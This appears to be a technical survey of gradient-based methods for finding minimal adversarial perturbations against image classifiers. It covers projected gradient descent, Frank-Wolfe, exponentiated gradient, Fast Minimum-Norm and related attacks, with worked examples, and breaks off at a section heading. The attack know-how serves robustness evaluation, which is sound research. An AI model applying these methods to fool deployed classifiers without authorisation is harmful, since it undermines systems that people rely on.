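# Projected gradient, Frank-Wolfe and exponentiated gradient methods for finding minimal adversarial perturbations

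## What a minimal adversarial perturbation is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong. The alteration is called the adversarial perturbation, δ. If the original input is x, the altered input is x + δ. Most research concerns image classifiers, for which x is a list of pixel values and δ can be too faint for a person to notice. A minimal adversarial perturbation is the smallest δ that changes the model's prediction. There is no formula for it in a deep neural network, so researchers search for it step by step, using gradients. Projected gradient descent, Frank-Wolfe and exponentiated gradient are three ways of taking those steps.

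Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found that tiny changes to a picture can make a network that recognises objects well misclassify it, which they had not expected because such changes do not alter what the picture shows. On MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, perturbations with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong left the digits hardly readable, but about half of them still got the right label. The direction of a perturbation therefore matters far more than its size, and one has to compute a good direction.

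How an attacker computes a minimal perturbation depends on their access to the model. *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes white-box access, where the attacker has the entire model, from black-box access, where the attacker has only its inputs and outputs. Training a network uses backpropagation to compute how a loss changes with each weight, then adjusts the weights. A white-box attacker can use the same backpropagation with the weights fixed to compute how a loss changes with each coordinate of the input. This is the gradient with respect to the input, and it has one number per pixel.

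The loss here is a quantity that the attacker wants to lower. The easiest example to picture is the margin, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. It is positive while the model is right, zero on the decision boundary and negative once the model is wrong. According to *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024), which compares more than 100 attack implementations, most attacks use the margin, a rescaled version of it, or the negative of cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Many papers instead describe the attack as maximising the training loss, which is equivalent to minimising its negative.

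### Two problems

Which perturbation δ is smallest depends on how size is measured, and three norms are in common use. The ℓ1 norm of δ is the sum of its absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is its largest single change. A limit on the ℓ1 norm favours large changes to a few pixels, whereas an ℓ∞ limit allows every pixel to change a little, since only the largest change counts. Under any norm, x + δ must still be a valid input. For an image with d pixel values between 0 and 1, this requirement is the box constraint x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

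An attacker then wants two things that pull against each other, a low loss and a small norm. Fixing a limit ε on the norm gives the fixed-budget problem:

minimise L(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

Insisting on a wrong answer and letting the norm vary gives the minimum-norm problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the model misclassifying x + δ, and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong class, while a targeted attack requires a particular one. For example, Szegedy and colleagues perturbed assorted photographs so that AlexNet, an image classifier, labelled them all "ostrich".

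The minimum-norm problem is the older of the two in this literature. Szegedy and colleagues stated it in the ℓ2 norm, with the box constraint. They approximated the solution by minimising a weighted sum of the norm and the loss with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, and searching over the weight. They noted that this would give the exact solution if the loss were convex, but for neural networks it generally isn't. The weighted sum remains a third formulation, which *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) presents alongside the fixed-budget one.

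### An example with an exact answer

Take a model with two input features and two classes, and the input x = (0.5, 0.5). Suppose that the margin after a perturbation is

2 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂

and that the answer flips when it reaches zero. (Strictly, zero is a tie, and any further push makes the answer wrong.) The attacker has to make 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ equal to 2 as cheaply as possible. Write w = (3, 4) for the two rates at which the features reduce the margin.

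The tool for this is the dual norm. For a norm ‖·‖, the dual norm ‖w‖∗ is the largest value that w·δ can take when ‖δ‖ is at most 1. In other words, it is the most reduction in margin that one unit of perturbation can buy. Hölder's inequality pairs the norms off: ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Since w·δ ≤ ‖w‖∗‖δ‖ always holds, and the attacker needs w·δ = 2, it follows that

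‖δ‖ ≥ 2 / ‖w‖∗

and a perturbation pointing in the best direction attains the bound.

| Norm of δ | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Smallest distance | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ norm: 4 | 2/4 = 0.5 | (0, 0.5) |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 norm: 5 | 2/5 = 0.4 | (0.24, 0.32) |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 norm: 7 | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 | (2/7, 2/7) |

Under ℓ1, a unit of change counts equally in either feature, so the attacker changes only the second, which has a weight of 4 instead of 3. Under ℓ2, the best direction is that of w, (0.6, 0.8), and the perturbation has length 0.4. Under ℓ∞, only the largest change counts, so the attacker changes both features by the same amount. Each solution is minimal only in its own norm. For example, the ℓ∞ solution has an ℓ1 norm of 4/7, or about 0.571, which is larger than the ℓ1 minimum of 0.5.

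All three solutions stay within the box, though the ℓ1 solution is on its boundary because it raises the second feature to exactly 1. If that feature had started at 0.7 with the same margin, it could have risen by only 0.3. The first feature would have had to change enough to cover the rest of the margin, increasing the ℓ1 distance to about 0.567.

For the fixed-budget problem on this model, ignoring the box, the lowest margin an attack can reach with budget ε is 2 − ε‖w‖∗. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 leaves the margin at 0.6, so the attack fails. A budget of 0.3 lowers it to −0.1, so the attack succeeds, but its perturbation of (0.3, 0.3) is slightly larger than necessary. The minimal distance is the threshold between budgets that are too small and budgets that allow the attack to succeed.

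The general rule, margin divided by dual norm, is older than adversarial examples. Mangasarian's *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (1997), a report on separating two sets of points, uses a closed form for projecting a point onto a plane in any norm. *DeepFool* (2015), by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, applies the idea to neural networks by replacing the network with a linear approximation at each step and finding the minimal perturbation for that approximation exactly.

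### From two features to thousands

The ℓ∞ row of the table is essentially the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It changes every pixel by ε in a single step, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. The step is exactly optimal for logistic regression, a linear model, if we ignore the box constraint. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, and perturbations with an ε of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

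Their explanation was that in high dimensions, many changes too small to see add up to a large change in the output. If a linear model has n weights of average magnitude m, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can shift its score by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even when ε is fixed. The factor mn is the dual norm of the weights. For 784 weights all of magnitude m, the dual norm is 784m for ℓ∞ perturbations, 28m for ℓ2 and m for ℓ1. Random noise doesn't add up in this way because its expected dot product with any fixed weight vector is zero, which largely explains why the noisy digits of 2013 were classified so much more accurately than the adversarial ones.

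The attack also works on deep networks. With the same ε of 0.25, it made a maxout network, which is not linear, misclassify 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that such networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind this conclusion. Many networks are piecewise linear, so it counted the linear pieces that a straight path crosses. The original image and its adversarial counterpart lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. This is evidence against the linear explanation. It also means that the formula above describes a network only near the current point, so an attacker who moves any distance should recompute the gradient.

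### Why deep networks have no such formula

A convex problem minimises a convex objective over a convex set of allowed points, so any local minimum is also a global one. Each of the two attack problems is only partly convex. In the fixed-budget problem, the feasible set is convex because it is the intersection of a norm ball and a box, but the loss is not convex when the model is a deep network, so a search can settle in a local minimum that is not global. The minimum-norm problem has a convex objective, the norm, but its feasible set is the region where the model is wrong, which is generally not convex.

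The region of misclassified inputs can be non-convex even for a linear model if there are more than two classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that the correctly classified inputs form a convex polyhedron. The misclassified inputs lie outside it, and a line between two of them can pass through it. For a linear model, finding the size of the minimal perturbation still takes little computation, because it is the smallest of the distances from the input to the polyhedron's faces. In a deep network, the region of correctly classified inputs is not a polyhedron, and there is no short list of faces to check.

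The minimum-norm problem is NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, as Croce and Hein note in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2020). Exact methods exist for some classes of network, but they require too much computation for large ones. The fixed-budget problem is also hard. Programs that try to prove a network robust within a given budget must either approximate or do much more computation, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

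NP-hardness is a worst-case result, and ordinary cases seem easier. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the ball, but with very similar losses. This is decent evidence that a single run reaches about as high a loss as gradient methods can. Mądry and colleagues concede that it doesn't rule out an isolated and much more damaging point that every run missed.

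### What a smallest perturbation is good for

If an attack succeeds with a perturbation of norm 0.4, the nearest misclassified point is at most 0.4 from the input. Every successful attack therefore gives an upper bound on the minimal distance, and a smaller perturbation gives a tighter bound. Scionis, Melis and colleagues base their evaluation method in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) on this fact. If we knew the minimal distance for every test image, the robust accuracy at any perturbation budget would be the share of images whose distance exceeds that budget. If we use an attack's distances instead, any error in the estimate overstates the model's robust accuracy.

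The error can be large. For one small MNIST network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the average minimal perturbation at 0.20 of the image's own ℓ2 norm. The method of Szegedy and colleagues gave 0.25 and the fast gradient sign method 1.0, so a reader who had seen only the last figure would have thought the network five times as robust. (The comparison is a little hard on the fast method, which had to use a single ε for all images.)

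A failed attack does not prove that there is no adversarial perturbation within a given distance, but a positive lower bound on the worst margin does. *SDP-CROWN* (2025), a method for verifying networks, computes this lower bound for ℓ2 distance and compares it with the upper bound that projected gradient descent finds. If the attack drives the margin below zero, it has found an adversarial perturbation, so the network cannot be verified as robust at that distance.

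### Three ways to take a step

Projected gradient descent takes a step against the gradient and, if the step leaves the feasible set, moves to the nearest point inside it. Frank-Wolfe finds the feasible point that minimizes a linear approximation of the loss and moves part of the way toward it. Exponentiated gradient keeps a list of positive weights, multiplies each by an exponential of its gradient entry, and rescales them to a fixed total.

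These sound like unrelated recipes, but each starts from the same gradient g, taken at the current perturbation δₜ. Each also minimises the same linear term ⟨g, δ⟩, the first-order estimate of how the loss will change, over the feasible set:

- Projected gradient descent minimises η⟨g, δ⟩ + ½‖δ − δₜ‖₂², where η is the step size.
- Exponentiated gradient minimises η⟨g, δ⟩ + KL(δ, δₜ), where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of positive weights is from another.
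- Frank-Wolfe minimises ⟨g, v⟩ alone to get a point v, and then sets δₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)δₜ + γv for some γ between 0 and 1.

The second term in the first two updates keeps the new point near the old one, where the linear estimate is still useful. Kivinen and Warmuth derived both updates from this trade-off in *Exponentiated Gradient versus Gradient Descent for Linear Predictors* (1997), a study of online prediction. Optimisation researchers now treat both as cases of mirror descent, which allows a family of distances, as *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) explains. Frank-Wolfe has no distance term and uses averaging to keep the new point near the old one.

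The three methods stay inside the feasible set in different ways. Projected gradient descent may step outside the set and must then project back onto it. Frank-Wolfe moves to a weighted average of two points in the set, which is also in the set because the set is convex. Exponentiated gradient's update always gives a point on the simplex, the set of non-negative weights that sum to 1. *MirrorCBO* (2025) explicitly contrasts this with projection. Perturbations can be negative, so an attack using exponentiated gradient needs the signed variant that Kivinen and Warmuth also devised.

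In the two-feature example, the gradient of the margin is (−3, −4) everywhere. Starting from zero, projected gradient descent first moves in the direction (3, 4). Frank-Wolfe under an ℓ1 limit moves toward the corner (0, ε). Each step of exponentiated gradient multiplies the two weights by e^(3η) and e^(4η), which increases the second feature's share.

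## How a search under a fixed limit becomes a search for the smallest perturbation

A fixed-budget attack lowers the loss as far as it can, and the loss usually keeps falling after the prediction has flipped. The attack therefore tends to use its whole budget, so the norm of the result mostly reflects the ε that the researcher picked. In the two-feature example, ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 and 0.45 give the perturbations (0.3, 0.3) and (0.45, 0.45), although 2/7 is enough to flip the prediction.

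One can shrink the perturbation afterwards, along the straight line back to the original input, until the prediction is about to flip back. This takes only a few forward passes, and here it turns (0.3, 0.3) into the exact answer. But shrinking keeps the direction, and in a deep network the direction that raises the loss most at a large distance may not be the shortest way across the decision boundary.

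Searching directly for the smallest perturbation is harder than searching under a fixed limit, as Rony, Hafemann and colleagues explain in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018). In the fixed-limit problem, both constraints apply only to the perturbation δ, so projection can enforce them. In the minimum-norm problem, one constraint applies to the model's prediction, and there is no simple projection onto the set of misclassified inputs.

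### Bisection

Bisection runs the fixed-budget attack repeatedly without changing it. The search starts with an interval that contains the minimal distance, say from 0 to 1, and runs the attack with ε at the midpoint, 0.5. If the attack succeeds, the search continues in the lower half of the interval, and if it fails, in the upper half. Ten runs reduce the interval's width to 1/1024 and so locate the minimal ε to about 0.001. If one run takes 100 gradients, the whole search takes 1,000. Each further decimal place takes three or four more runs.

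This search can go wrong because an attack can fail even when an adversarial perturbation exists within the limit. If this happens in the first run, at a limit of 0.5, the search can never return anything below 0.5, however good the later runs are.

In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) timed bisection with Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that sets its own step size, on 128 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They searched from 0 to 32/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, and five runs took 18 to 20 seconds, depending on the loss. A single run of their own minimum-norm attack took about 5 seconds, not counting the time they had spent tuning it. The median perturbations were 0.054 for bisection and 0.053 for the single run. This difference is negligible, because five halvings leave an interval 1/255 wide, which for the median image ran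 from about 0.051 to 0.055.

### A penalty on the norm

Another option is the weighted sum of norm and loss that Szegedy and colleagues minimised in 2013. Carlini and Wagner made this approach much stronger in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). In its untargeted form, their ℓ2 attack does the following:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(margin at x + δ, 0)

The second term vanishes once the model misclassifies the input, so only the norm is left to minimise. Carlini and Wagner considered seven candidates for this term. They enforced the box constraint by writing each pixel as a rescaled hyperbolic tangent, which always lies between 0 and 1, so an ordinary optimiser can minimise the sum.

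The result then depends on c. In the two-feature example, as long as the margin is positive, the objective has its minimum at δ = (c/2)(3, 4), where the margin is 2 − 12.5c. With c = 0.1, the solution is (0.15, 0.2) and the margin is still 0.75, so the attack fails. With c = 0.16, the solution is (0.24, 0.32), the exact ℓ2 minimum. Any larger c has the same exact solution in this linear model. In a deep network, with a limited number of steps, the loss term dominates when c is too large, and the resulting perturbation is larger than necessary.

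Nobody knows the right c in advance, and it varies between images, so the attack has to search for it separately for each one. Rony and colleagues found that the best values for MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, and that models whose training included adversarial examples often needed higher values.

*Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes the search used by the elastic-net attack, which penalises a mixture of the ℓ1 norm and the squared ℓ2 norm. The search starts at c = 0.001 and multiplies c by ten until an attack succeeds, then bisects between the largest c that failed and the smallest that succeeded. With nine runs, if the attack on an image first succeeds at c = 1, it does so on the fourth run. The other five runs narrow the interval between 0.1 and 1 to a width of about 0.03.

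This is also bisection, over c instead of ε, and it too takes a lot of computation. Rony and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack with nine values of c and up to 10,000 iterations for each. Even with early stopping, the attack needed an average of 54,007 gradients on MNIST. It took more than 35 hours on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection of larger pictures in 1,000 classes.

### Adjusting the penalty as the search runs

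To avoid the compute spent on restarts, one can change the weight during a single run. *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) treats the search as a game between two players. One player changes the perturbation to reduce the weighted sum of norm and loss. The other changes the weights in that sum, increasing the weight on the loss while the model still classifies the input correctly and reducing it once the model misclassifies it. Optimisation researchers call such methods primal-dual because they update the solution (the primal variable) and the penalty for violating a constraint (the dual variable) together.

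The perturbation needs a smooth loss, so Matyasko and Chau use log(1 + eᵐ), where m is the margin, while the weights depend on whether the model is actually wrong. Because the two players have different objectives, the game is not zero-sum, and the theory that Matyasko and Chau cite guarantees only a weaker kind of equilibrium.

The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms also have corners where the gradient is undefined. PDPGD therefore takes a gradient step on the loss alone, then applies a proximal operator, which balances reducing the norm against staying close to the point just reached. For ℓ1, the operator moves every coordinate towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.1, (0.05, 0.35) becomes (0, 0.25), so small changes disappear. For ℓ2, it shortens the whole vector, and for ℓ∞, it lowers the largest entries to a common magnitude.

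Each iteration takes one forward and one backward pass, as in projected gradient descent. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Matyasko and Chau report that their ℓ2 attack with ten restarts took 1,157 seconds, while Carlini-Wagner took 15,230. Their attack also found slightly smaller perturbations on an undefended model, averaging 0.204 compared with 0.213 for Carlini-Wagner.

### Adjusting the limit as the search runs

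One can do the same with ε. Rony and colleagues' Decoupled Direction and Norm attack is projected gradient descent in the ℓ2 norm with an ε that changes at every iteration. It takes a step of fixed length along the gradient of the cross-entropy. If the current image is adversarial, the attack multiplies ε by 0.95; otherwise, it multiplies ε by 1.05. It then rescales δ to have length exactly ε and clips the pixels to their valid range.

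Near the decision boundary, ε alternately rises and falls. One rise and one fall multiply it by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so it also drifts slowly downwards. The factor is 5% because 100 successive reductions from ε = 1 should be enough to reach the smallest possible change to an 8-bit image, which is one grey level in one pixel.

With 100 gradients per image, the attack took under ten minutes on the 1,000 ImageNet photographs, while Carlini-Wagner took 35 hours. The attack failed on 0.4% of the images, but its mean perturbation was 0.383, compared with 0.469 for Carlini-Wagner. On MNIST, Carlini-Wagner's mean perturbation was slightly smaller, at 1.396 compared with 1.456.

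The rescaling limits the method to ℓ2. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) point out that forcing δ to have norm exactly ε hinders exploration under other norms, especially those that favour sparse changes. Their Fast Minimum-Norm attack replaces the rescaling with a true projection, which leaves δ unchanged if it is already inside the ball. The attack also uses the margin instead of the cross-entropy as its loss.

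### Fast Minimum-Norm, line by line

The attack starts from δ = 0 with no adversarial perturbation on record, and repeats these steps for a fixed number of iterations, K:

1. Compute the margin at x + δ and its gradient g.
2. Update the limit ε.
   - If the model is still right and no iteration has succeeded yet, set ε = ‖δ‖ + margin / ‖g‖∗.
   - If the model is right but an earlier iteration succeeded, multiply ε by 1 + γ.
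   - If the model is wrong, record δ if it is the smallest success so far. Then multiply ε by 1 − γ, or set it to the norm of the recorded δ if that is smaller.
3. Take a step of Euclidean length α against the gradient: δ ← δ − α g/‖g‖₂.
4. Project δ onto the ball of radius ε.
5. Clip x + δ to the box.

At the end it returns the recorded δ.

Before the first success, the attack sets ε using the formula from the two-feature example, margin divided by dual norm, applied at the current point. This estimates the distance to the boundary, so the attack needs no initial guess for ε and can reach the boundary quickly. After a success, ε is probably only slightly too small or too large, so the attack changes it by a few per cent at a time.

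Step 3 uses only the direction of the gradient. Its length can vary by orders of magnitude between models and points, so dividing by it makes the step size predictable. However, α then has to suit the norm. A step of Euclidean length 1, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by only 0.018. Pintor and colleagues therefore tried initial steps of 10 to 1,000 for ℓ∞ and 1 to 10 for the other norms. Clipping in step 5 cannot push δ back out of the ball, because x is inside the box and so clipping can only make changes smaller.

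Both γ and α decay along a cosine curve. For γ the schedule is

γₖ = γ_K + ½(γ₀ − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K))

which falls slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. In the original experiments γ fell from 0.05 or 0.3 to 0.0001. Without the decay, ε would go on swinging by several per cent around the boundary for ever.

Here are three iterations on the two-feature example under the ℓ1 norm, where the minimum is 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, α stays at 1 and γ at 0.05.

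| Iteration | Margin at the start | New limit ε | δ after projecting and clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | (0.15, 0.35) |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.5375 | (0.069, 0.469) |
| 3 | −0.081 | 0.511 | (0, 0.5) |

The first limit ε is exactly right because the model is linear, but the step goes in the direction (3, 4) and the projection does not put all the change into the second feature. The attack falls short, so ε grows by 0.15/4. Iteration 3 starts from a misclassified point, so the attack records the perturbation's norm, 0.5375, and shrinks ε. The next projection removes the change to the first feature, and clipping brings δ to (0, 0.5), the true minimum. The margin there is zero, which counts as a failure, so the smallest recorded norm stays at 0.5375 until later iterations, with smaller steps, land just across the boundary.

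### How well it did, and what tuning added

In 2021, Pintor and colleagues compared the attack with four others at 1,000 forward passes per image, and chose the best of 10 to 16 runs for each image and attack. The attack's advantage was clearest under ℓ1, where its median perturbations on three robust CIFAR-10 models were 3.04, 3.43 and 8.26, against 3.75, 4.29 and 8.62 for the closest competitor. Under ℓ2 the attacks performed about equally, though on one strongly defended MNIST model Decoupled Direction and Norm found a smaller median perturbation, 0.79 against 0.94.

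They also compared it with projected gradient descent at fixed limits on two ImageNet models. It succeeded more often in five of the six comparisons and tied in the other, so a search for the smallest perturbation can do at least as well under a fixed limit. But the baseline was plain projected gradient descent with a single tuned step size.

Auto-PGD, however, outperformed the original Fast Minimum-Norm. Mura and colleagues ran both attacks on twelve robust models at the usual ℓ∞ limits. Fast Minimum-Norm missed perturbations that Auto-PGD found, leaving robust accuracy 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher on every model.

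HO-FMN is an attempt to close this gap by making the parts of the attack interchangeable. The loss can be the margin, the cross-entropy, or the margin divided by a gap between the model's top scores. The optimiser can be gradient descent with momentum or an adaptive method, either Adam or AdaMax. For gradient descent, the step size can follow the cosine curve or fall whenever progress stalls, which makes twelve combinations overall. For each combination and target model, Bayesian optimisation runs 32 trials. It fits a statistical model of how the settings affect the median perturbation and uses it to choose which settings to try next.

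HO-FMN also changes the step. It moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest among all vectors of ℓp norm 1, instead of dividing the gradient by its Euclidean length. For ℓ∞ this is the sign of the gradient. Frank-Wolfe's linear minimisation oracle solves the same problem, but Frank-Wolfe then takes a weighted average of the result and δ, while HO-FMN adds the result to δ and projects.

The tuned attack lowered robust accuracy by 1.9 to 3.9 points compared with the original and beat Auto-PGD on ten of the twelve models. The wins over Auto-PGD are small, between 0.1 and 1.4 points on 1,000 test images, and on CIFAR-10 they compare the best of three tuned configurations with the better of two untuned ones, so the safer conclusion is that tuning made the attack about as strong as Auto-PGD. The most reliable combination, gradient descent with the cosine schedule and the rescaled margin,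 was close to the original attack and came first on six of the nine CIFAR-10 models. Much of the gain therefore probably came from the loss and well-chosen settings rather than from a better optimiser.

The 32 tuning trials took about 263 seconds, compared with 7.5 seconds for one attack on the same batch, and each new model needs a new search. Tuning makes sense for attacking thousands of images, but hardly for a hundred.

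### Aiming at the decision boundary

DeepFool and its successor, Fast Adaptive Boundary, need neither a limit nor a penalty, since both move directly towards a linear approximation of the decision boundary. DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point it reaches. Nothing in the method keeps that point close to the original image, because each step takes the shortest path to the approximate boundary from the current point.

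Suppose that the search in the two-feature example has wandered to δ = (0.3, 0). The nearest boundary point from there is (0.432, 0.176), whose length is 0.466, although the nearest point from the original input is only 0.4 away. Fast Adaptive Boundary, which Croce and Hein introduced, computes both projections, respecting the box in each, and takes a weighted average. The weight on the projection from the original input is

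d₁ / (d₁ + d₂)

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances to the approximate boundary from the current point and from the original input. Croce and Hein capped this weight at 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With the cap, the example gives (0.413, 0.190), of length 0.455.

That is a modest improvement, and the weight falls to zero once the search reaches the boundary. Therefore, whenever the attack finds a misclassified point, it takes a backward step, moving 10% of the way back to the original input, and starts again from there. It also aims slightly past the approximate boundary to cross the real one. At the end, it uses three forward passes along the line to the original input to trim any remaining excess.

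Croce and Hein prove that multiplying all the model's scores by a positive constant doesn't change the result. This matters more than it sounds. They attacked one defended CIFAR-10 network with projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy, and 90.2% of its answers survived. When they divided its scores by a million and used a larger step, 2.5% survived. The defence had merely made the scores so large that the gradient rounded to zero. Fast Adaptive Boundary brought the original network down to 0.3% with no adjustment. (Fast Minimum-Norm shares this property, since it uses only the sign of the margin, the direction of the gradient and the ratio of margin to gradient.)

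The drawback is that the attack needs a gradient for every class to find the nearest boundary. This is manageable with ten classes, but for ImageNet's thousand, Croce and Hein recommend a version that targets one chosen class at a time.

### Which approach suits which method

Projected gradient descent fits the moving limit best. Projecting onto a ball is equally easy at any radius, and if ε shrinks so that the current point lies outside the ball, the next projection brings it back in. Decoupled Direction and Norm and Fast Minimum-Norm are published methods that work this way. In 2026 Scionis and colleagues added APGD_min, a version of Auto-PGD that uses the same scheme. It scales the step size in proportion to ε, and at set checkpoints it can halve the step size and restart from the best perturbation found so far.

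Frank-Wolfe needs a bounded set because each step minimizes a linear function, which has no minimum over the whole space. With a norm penalty and no limit, only the box would bound the search, and each step would head for a corner of the box, an image in which every value is 0 or 1. This is a poor way to look for a small change. Bisection suits the method better, since ε stays fixed within each run. A shrinking ball could also work if δ shrinks by 5% whenever ε does, because averaging keeps the new point inside the ball only if the old one was inside. The resulting image stays in the box because it lies between the original image and the previous one. Chen and colleagues' 2018 Frank-Wolfe attack uses a fixed limit, and bisection and the shrinking ball are possible extensions rather than established attacks.

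Exponentiated gradient combines naturally with a penalty, which can control the size of its weights if they don't have to add up to a fixed total. Published work already uses the update with an elastic-net penalty. PDPGD does something similar on a small scale, updating its two penalty weights by multiplication. One could also keep the total fixed at ε and rescale all the weights whenever ε changes.

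| Method | Bisection over ε | Moving limit | Norm penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient | Published | Published | Published, with a proximal step instead of the projection |
| Frank-Wolfe | Possible | Possible, if δ shrinks with ε | Poor fit |
| Exponentiated gradient | Possible | Possible, by rescaling the weights | Published |

Current minimum-norm attacks make little use of Frank-Wolfe or of exponentiated gradient steps on the perturbation. Scionis and colleagues assembled seven such attacks for their 2026 evaluation, including PDPGD, Fast Minimum-Norm and Decoupled Direction and Norm, and none uses either method.

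## Projected gradient descent

Each update in projected gradient descent has two parts, a step and a projection, which Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, write on separate lines. For a loss that the attacker wants to lower, they are

u = δₜ + η s(g)

δₜ₊₁ = P(u)

where g is the gradient of the loss at x + δₜ, η is the step size, s turns the gradient into a direction, and P is the projection onto the feasible set.

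### The direction

Textbook gradient descent uses s(g) = −g, so the step is longer where the loss is steeper. The attack that Mądry and colleagues made standard for ℓ∞ uses −sign(g) instead, which moves every pixel value up or down by exactly η. This is the fast gradient sign method, repeated with a smaller step size and a projection after each step. Kurakin and colleagues had already done this in 2016, and Mądry and colleagues' version differs mainly in starting from a random point.

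The name "projected gradient descent" is somewhat imprecise. Chen and colleagues point out that the attack is steepest descent with respect to the ℓ∞ norm. In the lecture slides *Mathematics of Data*, Cevher (2024) also calls the name incorrect and distinguishes the textbook method from the repeated sign steps that practitioners prefer.

The steepest-descent direction for a norm is the vector s that minimises ⟨g, s⟩ subject to ‖s‖ ≤ 1, where g is the gradient. (Papers that maximise the training loss call it the steepest-ascent direction.) Under ℓ∞, each coordinate of s can vary independently between −1 and 1, so the best choice is −sign(g), which is −1 where the gradient is positive and 1 where it is negative. Under ℓ2, ⟨g, s⟩ is at least −‖g‖₂ by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and s = −g/‖g‖₂ attains this bound. Under ℓ1, the whole step goes into the coordinate whose gradient is largest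 in absolute value, which is too slow to be much use in a large image.

In the two-feature example, the gradient of the margin is (−3, −4). With η = 0.1, the first step from zero is (0.1, 0.1) for ℓ∞, (0.06, 0.08) for ℓ2 and (0.3, 0.4) for the raw gradient, which is the only one of the three whose step size depends on how steep the loss is.

### Why the raw gradient works badly

When a model is confident about an image, the cross-entropy has almost no gradient there. In the two-feature example, the margin m is 2 at the start. With two classes the cross-entropy is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its gradient is

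(3, 4) / (1 + eᵐ)

which has a length of about 0.6 when m = 2. Now multiply the model's scores by ten, which changes none of its answers. The margin becomes 20, and the gradient's length falls to about 0.0000001. To move by 0.1, the attack needs a step size of about a million. On the decision boundary, however, the gradient of the rescaled model has length 25, and the same step size would throw the perturbation 24 million units away.

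Chen and colleagues describe the same dilemma with raw gradient steps. The iterate barely moves if the step size is small, but if it is large, the iterate soon leaves the feasible set and becomes practically stuck after projection. Taking the sign of the gradient, or dividing the gradient by its length, removes the problem by making every step equally long.

Neither helps if the gradient rounds to exactly zero, as it did in the defended network that Fast Adaptive Boundary broke. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports the same problem on another CIFAR-10 model. An attack using the cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 79.7%, while one using a rescaled margin, the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, reduced it to 44.5%.

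*Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared sign steps with raw gradient steps, tuning the step size for each. It tried sizes from 0.2ε to 2ε for sign steps and from 1 to more than 30,000 for raw steps. Each attack took seven steps against a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist attacks, with an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 8/255. Sign steps were only slightly more effective, reducing the model's accuracy to 43.2%, compared with 44.5% for raw steps. Sign steps pushed 86.9% of the pixel values to the limit, while raw steps pushed 59.1% there and left many unchanged.

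Yang and colleagues partly blame clipping. Suppose a pixel can change by at most 0.03 in either direction, and its raw steps are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.1. The attack clips the pixel's change to 0.03 after each of the first two steps. The third step takes the change to −0.07, which the attack clips to −0.03, so one weak gradient has reversed the effect of two strong ones. Their alternative keeps a running total of the raw steps and clips only the copy that goes into the model. The total after the third step is 0.9, so the pixel's change stays at 0.03.

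This change brought the accuracy down to 42.9%, slightly below the result for sign steps. Across 19 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, the new method won 17, usually by less than half a point, and tied two. Its lead shrank as the number of steps grew. So the sign isn't necessary, but dropping it gains little and makes the step size much harder to choose. Yang and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why sign steps work, but it gives only an upper limit on how much a step can gain in a network with one hidden layer, so it can't show that larger changes do gain more.

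### The projection

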